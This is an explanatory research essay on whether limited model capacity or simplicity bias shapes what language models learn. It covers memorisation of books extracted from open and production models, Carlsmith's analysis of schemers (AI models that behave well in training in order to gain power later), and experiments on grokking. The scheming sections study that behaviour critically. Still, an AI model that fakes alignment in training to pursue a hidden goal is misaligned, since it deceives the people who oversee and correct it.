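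For the largest open models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters has stayed in the same range for several years, because model size has grown about as fast as training data. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had 20 tokens per parameter. The 2026 figures are 21 for the largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), 19 for the one in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), 40 for the largest K2-Horizon and 43 for the largest in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). These models are about 50 to 100 times less overloaded than the 8-billion-parameter example. The ratio could also fall. Kimi (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which would need 58 trillion tokens to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio.

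These comparisons depend on which parameters are counted. The biggest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, and counting only those would give 670 tokens per parameter. The total is probably the better measure of memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of known size on 1,400 obscure factual questions. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in scores, and parameters in use at one time explained 41 percent.

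The 3.7 bits per token may also be too high for strong models, which predict text better. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post by an AI company, measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model on text it had not trained on. Its loss was 0.20 bits per byte on private code, 0.40 on research papers and 0.68 on mathematical reasoning, which is between 1 and 3.4 bits per token at five bytes per token. At those rates, the model's 33 trillion training tokens contain enough unpredicted detail to fill its capacity about 6 to 19 times. Synthetic text may lower the amount of unpredicted detail further, since much of it restates other documents, and nearly half of the K2-Horizon corpus is synthetic.

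Every model in the table has more training text than it can hold, by any of these estimates. It is less certain that each one is full, because Epoch AI lists a single pass through the data for almost every model, while the networks that reached 3.6 bits per parameter trained on hundreds of passes. The strongest commercial models could also differ, because their developers don't publish parameter counts, and Li estimates that several may be larger than any open model.

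### Whole books in an overloaded model

Large models can reproduce some documents at length, even when their training text exceeds their capacity hundreds of times over. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tests 14 models on 200 books, measuring how likely each model is to continue a 50-token passage with exactly the next 50 tokens. For many books, most of the models had memorised little of the text. But the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had memorised most of several books, and a few in their entirety. Smaller models had memorised less of the same books.

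Commercial models show the same unevenness. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, reproduced two whole novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word, but in most cases the output matched part of the first chapter and then diverged from the book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, found a good deal more extraction when they counted nearly identical output as well as exact matches.

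Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, point out that most research measures memorisation on random samples of the training data. This gives an average rate, which can be low even when a model has memorised a few works completely.

A novel of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens. If a model can't predict 2.5 bits of each token, storing the whole novel takes 300,000 bits, or 38 kilobytes. A 70-billion-parameter model that stores 3.6 bits per parameter has room for 252 billion bits, so the novel takes up about a millionth of its capacity, and a tenth of the capacity would hold 84,000 such novels. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, the full capacity would come to less than 0.02 bits per token, so a memorized novel gets about 150 times its even share.

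Which texts get that share depends on how often they are repeated, as does which exceptions to a rule are worth storing. If the novel's passages appear 1,000 times, across copies, reviews and collections of quotations, using 300,000 bits to store them reduces total surprise by 300 million bits.

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reviews work in which models trained on data containing duplicates produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Models rarely memorise a text that appears only a few times, and the amount they memorise grows faster than the number of copies. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), even a 1-billion-parameter model completed many training documents word for word, most notably software licences, which programmers copy into many projects.

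A language model can memorise unusual text even if it appears only once in the training data. Morris and colleagues found that a 20-million-parameter network that had reached its capacity memorised the deduplicated web passages with the rarest words most thoroughly. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the network could recite one Japanese passage in full after a single token. What it had learned about English didn't help it predict these passages, so it could reduce its error on them only by memorising them.

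Size matters because it determines how rare something can be and still survive training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analyse a simple network that learns a mixture of tasks, each of which consists of several features. They prove that a network with room for N features ends up with the N that have the highest

u = π × λ,

where π is how often the task appears and λ is how much of the task's answer the feature explains. A minor feature of a common task can therefore displace the main feature of a rare one.

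In another experiment, language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters trained on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. The tasks appeared at controlled rates, from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks, though the small models would have had enough room for those tasks if they had trained on nothing else. In a simplified network, a small version learned a little of a rare task from each example, but updates for common tasks overwrote that learning before the next example arrived. A larger version kept the partial learning and built on it.

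The larger models retained scattered examples of the rare tasks long enough to find what they shared, so they learned the tasks' general structure and could answer examples they had not trained on. This complicates the idea that networks learn principles when they are short of memory and lists when they have room to spare. A full memory pushes a network towards a general rule for common patterns, but a network may need spare memory to find the rule for rare ones.

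How developers calculate a model's loss also affects what it stores. *Apertus* (2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters whose loss calculation skipped some of the tokens in each text. The developers planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each, and neither model could recite them. These models had as much capacity as others of their size, but their training put less pressure on them to store exact wording.

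### From text to values

Morris and colleagues measured how models store text. They did not test models' tendency to grant or refuse requests, so using their results as evidence about values requires further inference.

Verdicts do seem to face some competition for space, since pretraining text exceeds the capacity of even the largest models in the table. If networks store verdicts the way they store text, they will keep a shared rule for common cases and lose rare exceptions, and larger networks will keep rarer exceptions. Larger models would then follow the details of their training more closely, which is the opposite of what the argument from compression to broad goals implies. However, Huang and colleagues tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, on tasks that involved comparing and adding symbols.

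The step about compression is weaker. In the text experiments, a network compressed the same data that had filled it up. An AI system's values come largely from post-training, which usually uses little data relative to the model's capacity. Those values would be compressed only if pressure from trillions of tokens of web text also affected a much smaller set of verdicts stored in the same weights, and Morris and colleagues did not test for this. The savings are also small. In the earlier example of a rule with a 2 percent exception rate, storing an exception saved fewer than 6 bits, whereas storing an unusual passage can save hundreds each time it appears.

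Being able to recite a text is also different from being disposed to act on it. A model that can recite *1984* has stored a detailed description of a society under constant surveillance, but this doesn't make it favour surveillance. Pretraining leaves a model with descriptions of many moral outlooks, some of which contradict each other, and the bits that describe them are separate from whatever makes the model act on one of them.

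Li's results suggest that how a network stores its values also matters. Li distinguishes skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, from arbitrary facts. Better training methods have packed skills into fewer and fewer parameters, but arbitrary facts are hard to compress this way. Across 100 open models of different ages, the number of obscure facts a model had stored depended on its size and hardly at all on when it came out. A general disposition such as honesty looks more like a skill, while a company's rule that its assistant must never discuss a particular competitor looks more like a fact, since it can't be derived from a general principle. If so, limited capacity would mainly affect the arbitrary rules, and a model could lose many of those without its broader dispositions changing.

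## How many parameters a simpler goal would save

The fewer parameters a simpler goal would save, the less a network's limited capacity can favour it. Carlsmith estimated this saving in the *Simplicity arguments* section of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). The report is about schemers, AI models that behave well in training because this will help them gain power later. Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, so training could settle on a very simple one. A model that behaves well without scheming needs a more specific goal, such as following instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way. If that goal takes more parameters to store, training might favour the schemer.

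### Two ways for a simple goal to win

Carlsmith distinguishes two frames. In the "contributors to reward" frame, which corresponds to budget pressure, training selects only for high reward, and a simple goal helps by freeing parameters. In the "extra criteria" frame, which corresponds to simplicity bias, training also selects for simplicity itself.

Carlsmith compares training to a house buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has some poorly understood tastes. He would look at the prices to predict which house the buyer chose. Hubinger told him that the two frames are views of the same question, since one can hold either the reward or the bias fixed and compare models on the other. Carlsmith isn't convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. The distinction matters for the effect of scale, since adding parameters should ease budget pressure but not necessarily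 simplicity bias.

Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the program you would get by rewriting the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so the result depends on the language chosen. Carlsmith mostly counts the parameters the network itself uses to encode the algorithm, because training actually has to allocate those parameters.

### A millionth and a twenty-billionth

His first estimate starts from what large language models already know. GPT-4 can represent a great many complex human concepts, including honesty and helpfulness, with something like a trillion parameters. (The same figure for GPT-4's size appears in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.) Suppose that at most 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model, or 10 billion parameters, goes to concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at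 least 10,000 of them. Each then takes at most

10,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters.

A schemer whose goal took up a single parameter would save 999,999 of them, about a millionth of the model.

Carlsmith thinks a million parameters per concept is a conservative figure. He notes that Webster's unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words, and if the model had an equally complex concept for each word, each concept would take 20,000 parameters. The 1 percent share for concepts is a guess, but even if concepts like honesty filled the whole model, each would take up no more than a ten-thousandth of it.

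The second estimate is much smaller because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its developers reward in order to fake it. The model needs parameters to store the concept either way, so the only extra parameters are those that turn it into a goal. Hubinger describes these as a pointer, a short instruction to pursue a concept stored elsewhere in the network.

Suppose the model has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. A different 50-bit string for each is enough to tell them apart, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If the honest model's goal has a pointer of average length and the schemer's pointer takes no bits, the schemer saves at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters out of a trillion, or one twenty-billionth of the model. This rate overestimates the saving, since language models have stored about 3.6 bits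 per parameter.

Pointers also get relatively cheaper with scale. A model with a thousand times as many concepts needs only about 10 more bits per pointer.

### The price of a list of verdicts

Both estimates are for a single goal, and encoding preferences case by case takes more parameters. At one bit per preference label and one parameter per bit, storing a million labels would take a million parameters, or a millionth of a trillion-parameter model.

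Real preference datasets fall on both sides of a million pairs. Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which the Olmo team released in 2025, has 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest open collections, which started with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after people and language models checked them.

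Reinforcement learning supplies similarly little information. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, the usual methods provide roughly one bit per episode, meaning one attempt at a task. Each update to the weights is the product of the direction that would make the attempt more likely and a score for how well the attempt went. The direction depends only on the model and its own output, so only the score contains information about what the developers reward, and a single rough score holds about one bit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits of this kind.

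The table shows how many parameters each item would use in a trillion-parameter model, assuming one parameter per bit. The last column gives a scaling-law estimate of how much the model's loss would fall if those parameters were free for other uses.

| What the model stores | Parameters | Share of the model | Fall in loss if freed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pointer to an existing concept | 50 | 1 part in 20 billion | 1 part in 40 billion |
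| 259,922 preference labels | 260,000 | 1 part in 3.8 million | 1 part in 7.7 million |
| A separate copy of a concept like honesty | up to 1 million | 1 part in 1 million | 1 part in 2 million |
| Rewards from 5.3 million episodes | 5.3 million | 1 part in 190,000 | 1 part in 380,000 |
| 26 million preference labels | 26 million | 1 part in 38,000 | 1 part in 77,000 |

A compact encoding would save most of these amounts. If a 500-bit rule predicted all but 2 percent of the 259,922 labels, the rule and its exceptions would take about 37,000 bits, saving about 223,000.

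Written answers again take far more capacity to memorise than labels. The Olmo team's companion dataset for supervised training has 2.15 million examples. If they average 1,000 tokens, and each token holds one bit, the rate Thinking Machines gives for such data, they hold about 2 billion bits, or 0.2 percent of the model. Thinking Machines notes that this is enough to memorise every answer word for word, which is more than a model needs to learn how to answer well. Most of those bits concern wording and facts, and only some affect what the model favours.

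### What a freed parameter is worth

A scaling law describes how loss falls as networks grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied four families of open language models and found that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width, the number of values that a layer passes on for each token. Most weight matrices have about as many rows and columns as the network is wide. With a fixed number of layers, then, parameters grow with the square of the width, and loss falls with the square root of the number of parameters. In symbols, L is proportional to P^−a with a = 1/2, and for small changes

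relative fall in loss = a × relative increase in parameters.

Freeing a millionth of the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about half a millionth. If developers add layers in proportion to width, a is 1/3 and the gain is even smaller.

By the same formula, the gain from one freed parameter is a × L / P. Since L shrinks as P grows, the gain is proportional to P^−1.5, so it is 1,000 times smaller in a model with 100 times as many parameters. Limited capacity therefore puts much less pressure on a goal of fixed size in a large model than in a small one.

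The law compares separately trained networks, so reassigning parameters within one network might reduce loss by more or less than it predicts. Some loss remains at any network size because text is partly unpredictable. The percentages apply only to the loss that size can reduce, so they somewhat overstate the change in total loss.

### Whether training could act on so small a gain

Training estimates the loss from batches of tokens, so the estimate is noisy. Suppose each batch has a million tokens and the surprise of individual tokens varies by about 3 bits. The batch average then varies by about 0.003 bits by chance. At a loss of 2.5 bits per token, the million-parameter saving lowers the average by 0.00000125 bits, which is 2,400 times smaller than the noise.

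A weak push can still outweigh random ones if it always points the same way, because its effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random pushes partly cancel and grow only with the square root. On these numbers, the saving would outweigh the noise after about 2,400 squared, or 6 million, steps. Carlsmith reports an informal estimate that training a trillion-parameter model might take more than a million steps. The 50-parameter pointer would need over 2 quadrillion. These step counts are probably too high, since much of the noise would affect both versions of the model alike and cancel out. Even so, the pointer would need so many steps that budget pressure seems very unlikely to determine which of two goals a model learns if they differ only in their pointers.

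The scaling law measures how much parameters help a model predict pretraining text. Also, if developers stop training on that text before they shape the model's values, the benefit of freeing parameters is much smaller than the table suggests.

Carlsmith also compares the saving with the extra computation that scheming requires, since a schemer has to work out that good behaviour now serves its long-term goal. If this takes ten steps in a network that can perform at most 10,000 sequential steps on each input, it uses at least 0.1 percent of the available steps. That is 1,000 times the share of parameters that a schemer saves in his first estimate. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving from a simpler goal, though he thinks other factors, such as how early developers stop training, could matter more than either.

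### The same 50 bits under a simplicity bias

Fifty bits are negligible as a share of a trillion parameters, but they could matter a lot if training favours short descriptions for their own sake. One theoretical result, the Levin bound, says that randomly chosen parameters implement a given function with probability at most 2^−K, up to a constant factor, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the function. Each extra bit therefore halves the bound. If training chose goals with probabilities exactly proportional to 2^−K, a goal with a pointer 50 bits shorter would be about a quadrillion times more likely. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so adding more wouldn't shrink this advantage.

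There are good reasons to doubt that training works this way. Carlsmith suspects that the Levin bound may be almost uninformative, because under any probability distribution, likelier outcomes can be given shorter descriptions. He takes more seriously the experiments in which networks with random weights tended to implement simple functions. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a critique of Carlsmith's report, makes the related objection that if "simple" means having a short description in an efficient language, then it just means "likely", and our intuitions about which goals are simple can't tell us what training will produce.

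Training may also overcome long odds easily. Carlsmith gives a toy example with 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, in which each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to find the rare goal. By the same reasoning, 50 steps would make up for a 50-bit difference. This only works if the training examples favor the more complicated goal. When two goals earn the same reward on every example, more steps don't separate them, and a simplicity bias could decide the outcome.

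A very strong bias towards simple goals could produce a model whose goal is unrelated to its training. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal in a model's picture of the world. Training that selected only for simplicity and reward would then produce a schemer with that goal, even if every training task had been about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith doubts that training would work this way. He thinks people who worry about scheming usually expect goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold in general. He also points out that a bias towards simple beliefs may not carry over to goals. Simple theories tend to be true, which may partly explain why gradient descent works so well, but there is usually no true goal for a simple goal to match.

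### Verdicts on new cases

A large model could store all 26 million labels, but a table of them would have no label for a new pair of responses.

The Skywork models are a useful test because they judge such new pairs. They are reward models, networks that score responses so that developers can train an assistant to produce high-scoring ones. Their developers trained them all on the same 26 million pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks. The versions built on Qwen3, a family of open language models, averaged 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters, 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion.

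Even the smallest network had plenty of room to memorize the labels. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold about 2.2 billion bits, and the labels would have filled only about 1.2% of that. A shortage of room therefore can't explain why it learned something that carried over to new cases. Simplicity bias might explain it, as might the concepts these networks had already learned in pretraining. A network that can tell a correct proof from a wrong one needs to learn very little more to prefer the correct one.

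The rise in scores with size fits this explanation. If storing the labels were all that took capacity, the 0.6-billion-parameter version would have done about as well as the 8-billion one, since both had far more room than the labels needed. The extra parameters seem to have improved the model's understanding of the responses. If so, recognising cases does take far more capacity than storing the verdicts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the larger versions also began as more capable language models.

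Reinforcement learning makes stored verdicts even less useful. The model rarely writes the same response twice, so a verdict on one particular response would seldom earn reward again. This training therefore rewards whatever transfers from one attempt to the next, however much capacity the network has.

### Crowding inside a layer

A network can have spare capacity overall and still be short of it in one place. Each layer passes on a list of numbers for each token, and the length of the list is the layer's width. Large models have widths of a few thousand, but Liu, Liu and Gore point out that they have to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more abstract concepts. One number in the list, called a dimension, is a much larger share of the width than one parameter is of the whole model.

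Networks use superposition to represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to small models that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. In those models each feature has a direction in the layer, and the layer's numbers are the sum of the active features' directions. When there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, so reading one feature picks up traces of others. If few features are active at once, the network can filter out most of this interference.

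One measure of how much of a layer a feature uses, which goes back to work by Scherlis and colleagues in 2022, is

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²,

where w_i is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature that overlaps with nothing has C = 1 and takes up a full dimension. Two features of length 1 whose directions have a product of 0.5 get 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 each. Added up over all features, C can't exceed the width, so giving one feature more of the layer leaves less for the rest.

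Squeezing in more features costs surprisingly little. For n directions of length 1 in a layer of width m, the largest squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m × (n − 1)).

With 50,000 features in a layer of width 4,000, this is 0.000230. Adding 10,000 more features, one per special case, raises it to 0.000233, an increase of 1.4 percent. Doubling the width cuts the value by more than half. By this measure, 10,000 exceptions would barely crowd the layer, though replacing them with a single principle would remove almost all of that increase.

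The number of features active at the same time matters more. Shi and colleagues review a proof that a single linear readout, the simplest kind, needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features. Ignoring constants, 60 active features would need a width of 3,600, most of a layer with a width of 4,000. More elaborate readouts need a width roughly proportional to the number of active features. An exception about unconscious patients is inactive in nearly every conversation, so it causes almost no interference, whereas a value like honesty may be active in all of them. If this picture is right, crowding puts more pressure on the number of broad values a model applies at once than on the length of its list of exceptions.

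Training settings also affect how many features a network represents. In the small model that Liu, Liu and Gore trained, strong weight decay left only the most frequent features represented. With weak weight decay, or a version that pushed feature vectors towards a fixed length instead of towards zero, the same network represented nearly all of the features, with some overlap. Two networks of equal size could therefore differ in whether they drop rare exceptions or keep them in a noisier form.

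Crowding eases more slowly than total capacity grows. If a model's parameter count grows 1,000-fold and its number of layers stays the same, its width grows about 32-fold. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, the width grows only tenfold. Width could therefore still be short in models large enough to store the labels themselves easily. Using a feature can also take more room than storing it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, for certain families of yes/no tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task must be wider than a layer that merely stores the answers. A verdict that depends on several facts about a conversation is the kind of computation that needs this extra width.

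### What a pointer costs

The 50-bit estimate is only an average, and some concepts might take fewer bits to point to than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database in which pleasure is entry 15 and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, is entry 125,355. The first number takes 4 bits to write and the second takes 17. If the developers' intended goal is entry 12,634 and a goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, the intended goal needs 14 bits and the scheming goal at most 7, so the schemer saves at least 7 bits. He thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument for scheming, but he doubts that anyone should rely on the database picture. The picture also doesn't explain why a concept that is simple to represent would be simple to point to. Concepts that matter a lot in training, including the intended goal, might be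 especially easy to turn into goals.

Superposition suggests a different way to estimate the saving. If a concept is a direction in a layer, a pointer to it could be a set of weights that reads that direction, with one weight per dimension. In a layer of width 4,000, the pointer would have 4,000 weights, which is 80 times the estimate of 50 but only 4 billionths of a trillion-parameter model. Pointers to honesty and to power would have the same number of weights, so the simpler goal might save nothing.

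*Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions, and reports that post-training changes how the models read out what they represent. This result fits the idea that developers mostly redirect concepts a model already has, but it doesn't show that the changes are small or that any of them acts as a goal.

The pointer estimate also assumes that a network keeps its goal in one place, separate from the machinery that pursues it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argues that training is unlikely to produce this design, because a general-purpose engine that could serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one. On this view, as in shard theory, a "goal" is a convenient summary of many context-specific habits. Such a goal takes up all the parameters that the habits use together,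 which could be far more than 50. Merging the habits might then save much more than Carlsmith's second estimate, but it would also require parameters for the general-purpose engine.

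## Small networks that generalise although they could memorise

Nobody can count the bits in a language model's values, so estimates of how many bits a simpler goal would save are hard to test directly. Arithmetic on a small set of numbers is easier to study, because researchers can calculate how many bits a table of the answers takes and they know that a short rule gives every answer. If networks learn rules only because they lack the capacity to memorise, a network with enough capacity for the table should store the table.

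### A table and a rule that fit the same examples

Modular arithmetic works like a clock face. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again at 0. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2. Dividing 3 by 5 gives 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. When p is prime, every division except division by zero has exactly one answer, so the full division table has p(p − 1) entries.

Researchers train a network on some of the entries in a division table and test it on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare this to solving a Sudoku. The network sees each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to work out from the examples alone how 5 relates to 4. It can get every training example right by memorising each case or by learning the rule for division, but only the rule helps with the missing entries.

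In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises to new examples. In the best-known run, a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters was trained on half of the division table modulo 97. It answered the training examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it did little better than chance for about 100,000 steps and reached near-perfect accuracy only after close to a million.

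The training half of that table has 4,656 answers, which take about 31,000 bits to memorise. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured on similar transformers, the network could have held about ten times as much. Limited capacity can't easily explain why it still ended up with the rule when it had a lookup table that worked.

### Why training replaces a working table

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gave an influential early explanation. It proposed that two kinds of circuit, meaning internal mechanisms that turn an input into an answer, compete inside the network. One memorises the examples and forms quickly, while the other computes the rule and forms slowly. Weight decay then determines which one survives.

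To see how, consider what training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Once a network answers every example correctly, it can still reduce the prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay pushes the other way. A circuit is efficient, in their terms, if it produces confident answers with small parameters. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and letting the other one shrink, even when both already give the right answers.

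The size of the dataset determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters as the dataset grows because it has to accommodate each new example, while a circuit that computes the rule already covers new examples and needs no change. The memorising circuit is therefore more efficient only below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 113. They trained some one-layer transformers on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on large datasets where the rule dominated. The memorising networks needed larger parameters as the dataset grew, but the networks using the rule did not.

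The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on only a small part of the table, because memorising those entries becomes more efficient than using the rule. Nobody had reported this effect before. In the experiments, test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero once the remaining dataset was small enough, and the size at which it dropped didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. They called this "ungrokking". Near the critical size, a few networks (at least 6 of 200 runs) settled on a mixture of both circuits, one of them with 83 percent test accuracy.

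In this account, the scarce resource is the total magnitude of the parameters, which weight decay restricts however many parameters the network has. This is a form of simplicity bias, and it gives no reason to expect a bigger network to keep its memorised table. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the account is incomplete, because grokking also happens without weight decay, including in the million-step run described above. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect. They also considered only the size of the parameters and left out other constraints, such as limited room inside a layer.

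Ungrokking matters for values because developers often fine-tune a model on a much narrower set of cases than it was trained on before. If the result carried over to values, this fine-tuning could replace a general principle with a memorised list of cases. The experiments don't show that this would happen in a large language model, where later training rarely removes all the other uses of the principle.

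### Counting the bits in the table

Circuit efficiency concerns which solution training ends up with, but doesn't explain how the number of parameters affects which solution comes first. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extended the idea of competing circuits to networks of different sizes and found, using random labels, that larger networks memorise more of the addition table. Song and Ye then asked whether one could predict the size at which grokking begins.

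They trained two-layer transformers with a single attention head on modular division, giving each network half of the table. They varied the size of the network through its width d, from 10 to 1,000, using the narrowest networks only to measure capacity. The number of parameters is

P = 32d² + (2p + 9)d,

so for p = 113 it runs from about 5,600 to 32 million. Their main experiments used the ten primes from 97 to 139. For each prime and width they trained ten networks, changing the random starting weights and the random choice of training examples each time. Each network had up to 5,000 epochs, or passes through its training data.

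The number of bits needed to memorise the training data, which they call the dataset complexity, is

K = αp(p − 1) × log2(p + 2),

where α is the fraction of the table used for training and p + 2 is the size of the network's vocabulary, the p numbers plus the division and equals signs. For p = 113 and α = 1/2 there are 6,328 examples at 6.85 bits each, about 43,000 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to hold them, which means a width of 38.

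If room alone decided the outcome, networks narrower than that would have to find the rule or fail, and wider ones would memorise first. Song and Ye found a different pattern, with three regimes:

- The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the missing entries within their 5,000 epochs.
- Middling networks generalised with no delay after learning the training examples, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise them.
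- Larger networks memorised first and generalised later.

For p = 107, the middle regime extends to networks with nearly three times the capacity needed to memorise the training data. The data take about 38,000 bits, which 49,000 parameters can store. At a width of 62, the network had 137,000 parameters, yet at least one of the ten runs still generalised without delay. At a width of 64, all ten runs memorised first. Song and Ye count a size as grokking only when every run shows a delay, so the boundary depends on this strict criterion, and some networks in the middle regime memorised first.

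Limited capacity may still explain why the smallest successful networks generalised. For several primes, including 113, these networks were slightly too small to hold the table by this estimate, so training must have found something more compact. Although the rule for division can be written in one line, the smallest network that learned it had nearly as many parameters as the table would have needed. Some of those parameters may have been needed only to find the rule, not to store it. Either way, learning a rule that is short in English may reduce the number of parameters a network needs by much less than the rule's length suggests.

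### The time to memorise and the time to generalise

Song and Ye explain the three regimes by comparing how quickly networks of each size memorise and generalise. They measured the time to memorise as the number of epochs a network takes to learn a set of random labels with the same information content as the division examples, and the time to generalise as the number of epochs it takes to reach 99 percent accuracy on missing entries of the real division table. When generalising is faster, the network learns the rule before it finishes memorising the examples, so there is no delay. When memorising is faster, generalisation is delayed and the network groks.

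The measurements roughly follow two formulas:

time to generalise = A × p^a × P^−b

time to memorise = B × e^(γf)

Here f is the capacity fraction, K divided by the network's capacity. The fitted values are A = 802 million, a = −0.452, b = 1.11, B = 2.94 and γ = 15.5. Both times fall as networks grow, but the time to memorise falls much faster. For p = 113, doubling a network from 125,000 to 250,000 parameters lowers f from 0.44 to 0.22. According to the formulas, the smaller network takes about 210 epochs to generalise and about 2,800 to memorise, while the larger one takes about 96 to generalise and about 90 to memorise.

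One proposed reason for the exponential is interference. An update that improves one answer disturbs others that depend on the same parameters. Suppose that protecting each stored example removes a fraction c/P of an attempted update. After n examples, the part that remains is on average

(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P).

If progress is proportional to what remains, the time to memorise grows as e^(nc/P), and n/P is proportional to the capacity fraction. One choice of c gives values of γ between 11.6 and 15.4, close to the fitted value. Song and Ye made that comparison after seeing the data, and they present interference only as a candidate explanation.

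Because of the exponential, a network can have enough room for a table and still fill it very slowly. Song and Ye gave six networks 30,000 epochs to learn random labels for p = 113. The two with a capacity fraction of 0.49 took more than 10,000 epochs. The four at 0.56 and 0.60 did not finish, although they had well over one and a half times the capacity they needed in theory. Limited capacity therefore seems to act gradually rather than as a hard limit, slowing memorisation well before the network is full. This pressure can favour a rule even in a network that is overparameterised for its dataset.

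### How well the crossing predicts grokking

For each of the ten main primes, Song and Ye compared the size at which the two measured times cross with the smallest size at which every run grokked. The rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.988, where 1 would mean that both put the primes in exactly the same order. Adding the crossing to a prediction based on capacity alone also improved the fit.

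Grokking typically began at a size below the crossing, so the predicted size was about 48 percent too high. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the time to generalise and the delay come from the same accuracy curves, and ten primes are a small sample. The error varied with the training settings, and with a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 1, the prediction was typically more than four times too high. When Song and Ye varied the number of layers, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 2 of 25 cases, so the result may not hold for deeper networks.

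Extrapolated to larger primes, the formulas predict that no network of any size will grok consistently beyond a critical prime of about 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). The training data grow slightly faster than p², so a network needs many more parameters before it can memorise them quickly. By the time it is that large, it also generalises quickly, so the two curves no longer cross.

Song and Ye tested primes up to 199. The range of sizes that grokked narrowed, but five cases remained beyond the predicted limit of 168: three at 173, one at 181 and one at 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199, although at 197 eight of ten runs at one width generalised late, by one or two epochs. When they measured the two times directly at that prime, the curves still seemed to cross at around 12 million parameters, but the estimate was very uncertain. The evidence supports a shrinking region much better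 than a sharp end at 168.

As predicted, reducing the dataset brought grokking back. The table shows results for p = 197. The third column gives the size at which capacity matches the training data, and the last gives the smallest size at which all five runs grokked.

| Share of the table used for training | Bits to memorise | Parameters needed for capacity | Parameters when all five runs grokked |
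| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 percent | 74,000 | 94,000 | 110,000 |
| 30 percent | 88,000 | 113,000 | 210,000 |
| 40 percent | 118,000 | 150,000 | 760,000 |
| 50 percent | 147,000 | 188,000 | 3.3 million |

Doubling the data from a quarter of the table to half doubled the number of parameters needed to memorise it, but raised the size at which networks consistently memorised first by a factor of about 30. With ten runs per size instead of five, no network size consistently memorised first on half the table.

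### What extra parameters change

In these experiments, only networks with enough capacity to memorise the data could do so before generalising, but that capacity was far from sufficient. Extra parameters mattered mainly because they made memorising faster, and a larger dataset counteracted this effect.

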